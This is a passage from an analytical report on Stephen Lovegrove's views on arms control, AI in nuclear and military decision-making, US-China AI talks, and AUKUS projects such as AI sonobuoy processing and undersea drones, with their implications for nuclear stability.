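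The point about trade has held up only in part. Chips, which AI depends on, are one area where the split has deepened, and Washington has driven much of it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy because China was trying to build its own. He also said the US wanted to "de-risk", not to separate the two economies.

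Lovegrove still supported engagement with China on 19 November 2025, when Calvin Bailey, a Labour member of the Defence Committee, asked him whether AUKUS fitted the government's China policy. Lovegrove said that it did. He accepted that China posed a number of security challenges, but called it a critical trading partner and vital to solving some of the world's problems, so the idea that the UK could cut itself off was "obviously for the birds". He did not return to arms control talks in that answer.

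### Headlines and sceptics

Newspapers mostly reported the speech as a warning. *UK national security adviser warns of risk of miscalculating into nuclear war* (Bray, South China Morning Post) led with the need for better communication with China and Russia. That is a fair reading, although Lovegrove made the point as a comparison with the Cold War, not as a prediction. *World entering 'dangerous new age' amid rapid spread of lethal weapons* (Sengupta, Independent, 2022) concentrated on armed groups acquiring sophisticated weapons and did not mention AI. It applied the phrase "daunting prospect" to China, but Lovegrove had used it to describe all four of his categories of proliferation together. A Guardian editorial supported Lovegrove's argument.

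Sceptics doubt that Moscow or Beijing wants restraint. Christopher Ford, who ran non-proliferation policy at the US State Department during Donald Trump's first term, made this case at CSIS in December 2024, without mentioning Lovegrove. In *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, Ford (2024) objects to judging stability by nuclear weapons alone. He would call the world stable only if no great power could gain by using force of any kind against another. He compares this to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in game theory in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

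Stability in this sense protects whatever borders and alliances exist now, so only countries content with them will want it. Ford thinks Russia and China hope to overturn them. He also argues that nuclear stability can make smaller wars easier. Because neither side dares to start a nuclear war, Putin can attack a neighbour and use the fear of escalation to keep NATO from intervening, which Ford calls an "offensive nuclear umbrella". His remedy is more nuclear and conventional military strength and a greater willingness to accept sacrifice and risk. He thinks Russia and China would have a reason to negotiate only then.

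Lovegrove had already offered one answer, that some of the greatest breakthroughs in arms control came when tension between the West and the Soviet Union was at its peak. The history fits this only loosely. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both. But the first agreement limiting their strategic missiles (1972) and the Helsinki accords on European security (1975) came when tensions had eased, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

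A better reply starts from Ford's own premises that stability depends on hard calculations of interest, not on good faith, and that a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a regional conflict. Even a ruthless government has an interest in keeping such a conflict from turning nuclear by mistake, so it has a reason to keep a channel open. Lovegrove also proposed talks alongside military strength. He called deterrence "indispensable" and applauded German and Japanese rearmament.

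Lovegrove and Ford mainly disagree about what to do first. Lovegrove wanted to talk at once, while Ford would first change what Russia and China stand to gain. Ford's argument is strong where a government benefits from its opponent's fear, because that government will not want to calm it. Lovegrove himself said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric was meant to intimidate. Lovegrove's case for not waiting is stronger on accidents and false alarms, because nobody benefits from them.

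### Nuclear diplomacy since the speech

Events soon tested his belief that confidence-building could advance "irrespective of wider political contexts". On 5 August 2022, nine days after he spoke, China cancelled several sets of military talks with the United States in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The NPT review conference ended on 26 August without an agreed document, because Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which its troops were occupying. The conference's failure is only weak evidence against Lovegrove's view, because he had told Jones that most such conferences do not produce a document that everybody then puts into practice.

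The loss of New START was more serious. Lovegrove had cited British support for extending the treaty as proof that he still valued formal limits. Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023. Moscow said it would keep to the caps on warheads and launchers but would no longer take part in the inspections and data exchanges that built confidence. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that this left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century.

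Lovegrove had singled out talks between the US and China, and officials from the two countries met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control discussion in nearly five years. China suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Talks may still reduce the risk of miscalculation, but the suspension suggests that China treats them as a favour it can withdraw, which makes them least dependable during a crisis over Taiwan, when they would be most useful.

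On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date and announced no negotiations on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused to join three-way talks on cuts, on the grounds that Washington and Moscow each have far more warheads than it does. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

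The three leaders also repeated the line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in 1985. Lovegrove had quoted it too, because the leaders of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT had endorsed it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after that endorsement, as Croucher notes, so a shared statement like this is evidently a poor guide to what a rival will do next.

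The meeting in Shenzhen was also narrower than the talks Lovegrove had in mind. He wanted the major powers to stop settling strategic stability among themselves, but the UK and France, both nuclear powers, did not take part. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters.

### Talks on AI

Diplomacy has produced more on AI than on nuclear weapons, though mostly promises that nobody can check. Around the time of Lovegrove's speech, the UK, the US and France jointly committed, in a paper for the NPT conference, to keeping humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" partly closes the gap that the UK's own promise of June 2022 had left for AI in warning systems.

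China did not join it, but American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. On 16 November that year, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was progress because China had said so jointly with the US, but the statement covered only the decision itself and so did not close that gap.

At the United Nations, many countries without nuclear weapons want to go further. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by a wide margin. The US and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. The resolution is not binding, and it has little force without the support of the countries that own the weapons.

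The UK invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over a year after Lovegrove left office, and both countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The most important talks since then have been between the US and China.

During Xi's state visit to the US in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November the dialogue should help the two countries avoid misunderstandings and share methods of testing AI models. This is close to what Lovegrove argued in 2022,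 but there is no evidence that either government took the reasoning from him.

After the summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. As AsiaOne reports it, the agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent did not define a "major" operation or say what the human would have to do, so approving a machine's recommendation in ten seconds might count.

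Neither side is ready to let the talks slow its AI development much. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said the new dialogue would meet by November, but public accounts of the summit do not make clear whether it did.

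The incident channel is the nearest thing in AI to the confidence-building measures Lovegrove wanted. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could also run into the problem of the Russian "exercise". If Beijing warned that a malfunctioning AI model, and not its army, was attacking American networks, Washington would have to decide whether to believe it, and a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The warning would be worth little unless it came with something the Americans could check for themselves, such as the model's activity logs or an offer to help shut it down.

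## His work on AUKUS and AI since 2022

Since returning to government work in 2024, Lovegrove has worked on AUKUS, through which Australia, the UK and the US develop military technology together. This work has had little to do with arms control, so most of what he has said about AI since then is about building it with allies.

Pillar 1 of AUKUS will give Australia conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers other advanced technology, including AI. The three governments announced the pact in September 2021, when Lovegrove had been National Security Adviser for six months. A speaker biography for a naval conference, UDT's *Stephen Lovegrove GCMG, KCB*, credits him with an "instrumental role" in creating it. The claim fits the job he held, though such biographies tend to overstate their subjects' roles.

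### The 2024 review and his present role

Lovegrove left government in 2022 and followed AUKUS from outside until Keir Starmer's new Labour government asked him to review it. He began in September 2024 and delivered his report just before Christmas. He told the Defence Committee in November 2025 that he could look at anything he liked, and that ministers wanted to know whether AUKUS was on track but did not doubt the basic idea. He had helped to create AUKUS, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

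The government announced his appointment on 7 April 2025 in *AUKUS partnership strengthened with Prime Minister appointing new Special Representative*, and he started the next day. The post was initially for 12 months. Ministers have since extended it for a second year, according to a written answer of 2 June 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026).

By then Starmer was close to losing office. Lovegrove said that he wanted to carry on under Andy Burnham but that the choice was Burnham's, as Bourke reported in *UK AUKUS envoy Stephen Lovegrove tells Australia ‘don’t worry about us’*. Burnham was appointing his cabinet by 21 July, and his chancellor was John Healey, who had commissioned the review with Starmer (Rogan 2026, *Andy Burnham's top Cabinet pick is good news for the special relationship*). Lovegrove was still Special Representative under Burnham on 17 September, when he spoke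 at CSIS's *AUKUS at Five*. His second year runs until April 2027, unless the government ends it early.

The role is advisory. Lovegrove told MPs that he had no executive authority, that about three Cabinet Office officials supported him, none of them full time, and that he had spoken to Starmer about AUKUS a couple of times since his appointment. He said this had not held him back, because many of the people he dealt with were former colleagues and he knew how to get things done.

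He mentioned to the committee that he was "involved in civil nuclear", and Bourke reports that he chairs Rolls-Royce SMR, which wants to build small nuclear reactors. Its majority owner, Rolls-Royce, makes the reactors for British submarines, and Lovegrove has cited the investment going into Rolls-Royce in Derby as a reason to think AUKUS is safe. This outside interest matters when he speaks about submarine spending but has no obvious bearing on what he says about AI.

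Under Pillar 1, Australia will buy three Virginia-class submarines from the US from the early 2030s, then build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, with the UK. Lovegrove expects the first British boat in about 2039 and the first Australian one a few years later. His review found that the English shipyard at Barrow needed to speed up, because it must build these boats alongside the submarines that carry the UK's nuclear missiles. American submarines will also operate from Australia in rotation. In October 2026 the Pentagon named the USS Colorado as the first (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*).

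### Too many ideas in Pillar 2

Lovegrove was blunter about Pillar 2. He told the committee that AI, quantum technology, cyber and hypersonics had been "relatively immature ideas" in 2021, and that by the time of his review there were too many ideas for his comfort. When Jesse Norman, a Conservative member, asked why progress had been so slow, he said the three countries had not concentrated on a small enough number of properly funded projects.

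Pillar 2 began with four areas: advanced cyber, AI and autonomy, quantum technologies, and undersea capabilities. It had eight by 2022, according to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission*. Lovegrove was wrong to place hypersonics in the original announcement, because it was one of the areas the governments added in April 2022. He remained National Security Adviser for another five months, so some of the sprawl he later criticised began while he was in office.

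The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, suggests that the governments may have chosen technologies first and then looked for problems to solve with them. AI, for example, can help with planning, intelligence, sonar and much else, so listing it does not commit the governments to building anything in particular.

Lovegrove answered with a set of tests for joint projects. A project should be advanced, useful to all three countries wherever their forces operate, and able to draw on know-how from each. All three should put serious resources behind it, and ideally their forces should be able to use it soon. He admitted that few programmes would pass, but said the rest might still be worth pursuing outside AUKUS.

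These tests favour improvements to equipment the allies already share over speculative research. A quantum sensor that might work in 2040 would do badly on the last test, however important it was. The tests also give each government a veto. Lovegrove's review had led to a shorter list of four proposed areas, which he could not name because he thought they were classified. Australia had agreed to them, but the US was still conducting its own review of AUKUS, under the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby, and nothing could proceed until that review finished.

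He was open to bringing in other countries with something special to offer, and mentioned Japan, France and South Korea. But he warned that developing equipment with one partner is hard, and that adding a second makes it harder.

Lovegrove considered the US relaxation of its arms export rules, known as ITAR, the most important change for firms hoping to work with American industry. But he also worried about small companies, which still struggled to afford the vetted staff and secure communications that defence work requires. This is a particular problem for AI if he was right in 2019 that most new technology comes from outside the defence industry, because a small firm may have a better algorithm than any large contractor but be unable to show it to an ally.

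### AI that listens for submarines

The one AI project Lovegrove described to the committee involves sonobuoys, which are buoys that carry underwater microphones. An aircraft drops a pattern of them, and each one radios back the sounds it picks up. Operators on board search for the sound of a submarine's machinery among the noise of ships, waves and whales. In December 2023 the three defence ministers said they would put common AI algorithms on aircraft including the P-8A Poseidon, which all three countries fly, to process data from each nation's sonobuoys.

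The project does well on most of his tests. All three countries hunt submarines, and new software can go onto aircraft that are already in service. Sharing know-how is harder, because an algorithm learns from recordings, and recordings of submarines are among a navy's most closely guarded secrets. Lovegrove said that losing your submarines' acoustic signature to an adversary was "a very dangerous place to be", and he did not want to relax the rules on sharing such information. If each ally holds back its best recordings, the shared algorithm will be weaker. The project is difficult to judge on cost because he gave MPs no budget for it.

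He named sonobuoys as the most notable area of progress in Pillar 2, but he did not say how well the AI had performed in trials. Such figures are probably secret, since an enemy could use them to work out how quiet a submarine needs to be. The rate of false alarms would matter greatly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the buoys pick up 100,000 sounds, of which 100 come from submarines. The AI flags 90 of those, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sounds, which is 999 false alarms. Only about 8 per cent of its alerts would be real, so a commander could not safely assume that any one alert was a submarine. The AI would still help operators by leaving them about 1,100 sounds to check instead of 100,000.

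Lovegrove told the committee that people should better understand how cyber and AI were likely to "complicate battlefield decisions". He did not explain the phrase, but he may have been thinking partly of false alarms. He listed this among the subjects on which he wanted more public debate, along with proliferation and attempts by hostile states to infiltrate British politics. He thought the government should publish a rolling series of narrower defence reviews, because people discuss a big review for a while and then set it aside.

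It was one of only three times he mentioned AI at the hearing. The others were when he included it among the immature ideas of 2021 and when he referred briefly to the sonobuoy work. Public accounts of his other appearances since 2025 are mostly about submarines and political commitment. In the Perth USAsia Centre's *What were the key takeaways from the UK's AUKUS review?* (2025), he explained his findings on submarine production, joint technology and public understanding. Shephard Media's *AUKUS settles into steadier waters as industrial pathways widen* reported that at a naval conference in 2026 he was keen to dispel the previous year's speculation about the future of AUKUS. Bourke's account of his talk at the think tank Policy Exchange in London that summer does not mention AI.

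### The first signature project

The US finished its review in December 2025, and the three defence ministers met at the Pentagon on 10 December to discuss what came next, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS goes 'full steam ahead' as partners shift from review to delivery* (2025). On 30 May 2026 they announced the first "signature project" of Pillar 2, which will provide payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles (underwater drones), with delivery starting in 2027. A payload is the equipment a drone carries, such as a sensor or a weapon.

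The *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) lists many possible uses, including protecting seabed cables and pipelines, surveillance, clearing mines, hunting submarines and striking targets. Each country will first develop its own payload, for a different purpose, in a form that fits the others' drones. The three will then develop and produce payloads together. The first stage is therefore closer to agreeing on a common interface than to the joint invention that Lovegrove said was the purpose of Pillar 2. It is still a sensible first step, because each country can deliver its part without waiting for the other two.

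The fact sheet does not mention AI, but the drones will need considerable autonomy. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an operator cannot steer a deep-running drone remotely. Its software has to navigate, avoid obstacles and select which sounds to report. The more the drone has to do on a long mission, the more it will depend on AI.

In September 2026 the UK and US fired a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre British underwater drone, in an AUKUS test. It was the first torpedo either country had launched from an uncrewed undersea vessel. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) announced the test and a new UK-US partnership on AI and autonomy. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. Australia is not part of that agreement, although it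 designed the torpedo jointly with the US. If Lovegrove is right about how hard it is to work with two partners at once, much of the AI work may end up in bilateral agreements.

### Slow progress and an unpublished review

Pillar 2 took more than four and a half years to produce its first signature project. A month before the project was announced, the Defence Committee published a report on AUKUS that found weak political leadership and stalled progress on Pillar 2, according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* presents the drone project as a sign of "maturity and momentum". One project is thin evidence of momentum, but it has a delivery date, so critics can check in 2027 whether it is on time.

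UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* reports that Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told MPs that Pillar 2 was less clear than Pillar 1 because new technology is complex, not because of poor management. MPs replied that the lack of focus made it hard to hold anybody responsible. Lovegrove's evidence is closer to the MPs' view. He shared some of their frustration and blamed how the governments had chosen and funded projects. He did ask for patience on one point, that no project could start until all three countries had agreed to it.

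The government has also broken the promise it made when it appointed him in April 2025, that a public version of his review would follow in due course. Seven months later Lovegrove told the committee that he would be "very happy" for one to appear, but that the decision was for Number 10. By April 2026 members were calling the failure to publish "deeply disappointing", the UK Defence Journal reported. In a written answer of 21 May 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis said for the Cabinet Office that the government would not publish the report, to protect contributors' confidentiality. He added that the US and Australia had also kept their reviews private, and that Lovegrove had set out his main findings in public.

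Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold interviews and technical details, but it does not explain why ministers could not publish a summary, especially as Lovegrove had already sent the allies a redacted version. He has supplied some of the missing information in his appearances, but he has not named the four proposed areas, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI is one of them or whether the drone project came from his list. The government's secrecy about its priorities makes it hard to have the public debate he wants about AI in warfare.

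In *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will*, Nicolas Groffman, a lawyer at a defence company, asks who will receive the raw data from the new systems and who will decide what others can see. This problem would remain even if the drones worked perfectly, and the three allies could disagree about it. If an American algorithm reports a Russian submarine near a British cable and Britain cannot examine the recording, its ministers will have to take the report on trust when they decide how to respond.

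### Better detection and nuclear stability

Lovegrove has not said publicly how this work fits his 2022 case for strategic stability, so the connection drawn here is this report's analysis. The two are in tension. Missile submarines are the most secure part of several countries' nuclear forces because they are very hard to find, so better sensors threaten them much as they threaten missiles on trucks.

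Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. The chance of finding all four is one in 10,000. If better sensors raise the chance for each boat to nine in ten, the chance of finding all four rises to about two in three. These figures assume that each search is independent. In practice, a breakthrough in sensors might expose every boat at once, which would be worse.

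The UK has more reason to worry about this than most nuclear powers. All its nuclear weapons are carried by submarines, and usually one of these submarines is on patrol, so in the same example the chance of losing its whole deterrent at sea rises from one in ten to nine in ten. Detection software could also spread beyond the allies, as Lovegrove feared other advanced weapons would, although an enemy would still need recordings of British submarines to train it well. Lovegrove told MPs that attack submarines are powerful because they hide in "still invisible oceans". Pillar 1 of AUKUS depends on the oceans staying that way into the second half of the century, which is in tension with the part of Pillar 2 that aims to make submarines easier to detect.

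For now, physics limits the danger, because a sonobuoy covers only a small patch of sea and an aircraft needs some idea of where to look before it drops any. Russia keeps many of its missile submarines close to home, where its own aircraft and ships can protect them, and it also has missiles on land. AI that analyses sonobuoy data faster does little to change this. Large numbers of drones would be much more threatening if they could wait off an enemy's ports for months and follow each submarine as it left.

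Better detection can also support stability. The UK needs to find any Russian attack submarine that tries to follow its missile submarine. If it succeeds, its deterrent is safer and it has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Drones could also help establish who damaged an undersea cable, which would make it easier to deter the deniable attacks that Lovegrove said kept him awake.

Moscow cannot easily tell these purposes apart, because a drone that protects a British submarine could also hunt a Russian one. Lovegrove expects most British boats to operate in the North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the far north, according to a report of his September talk by the Russian state news agency TASS, relayed by the Chinese site Guancha in *不止中国，AUKUS还想针对俄罗斯？* (2026). The headline means "Not only China, AUKUS also wants to target Russia?" Lovegrove seems to have made a narrower point, that it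 is artificial to treat the Indo-Pacific and the North Atlantic as separate, but many of Russia's missile submarines are based in those northern waters.

AI could make an incident there more likely. A drone that has lost contact with its operators might misidentify a Russian missile submarine as an attack submarine and follow it, and the captain could take this as preparation for a first strike. But a drone has no crew, so governments can lose one without feeling they must retaliate. When the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, Washington protested and China returned it within days. That drone was unarmed and collecting ocean data, and an incident involving an armed one close to a missile submarine would be much harder to resolve.

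Lovegrove's preference for regulating behaviour suggests a remedy. Nuclear powers could promise not to follow each other's missile submarines with drones, or promise to stay out of agreed patrol areas. Strategists discussed such sanctuaries during the Cold War. The rule would protect the UK's single patrolling submarine as well as Russia's boats. But it would be far harder to check than the ban on destructive anti-satellite tests, because a breach would happen underwater and the navy that detected it might not want to reveal how it did so.
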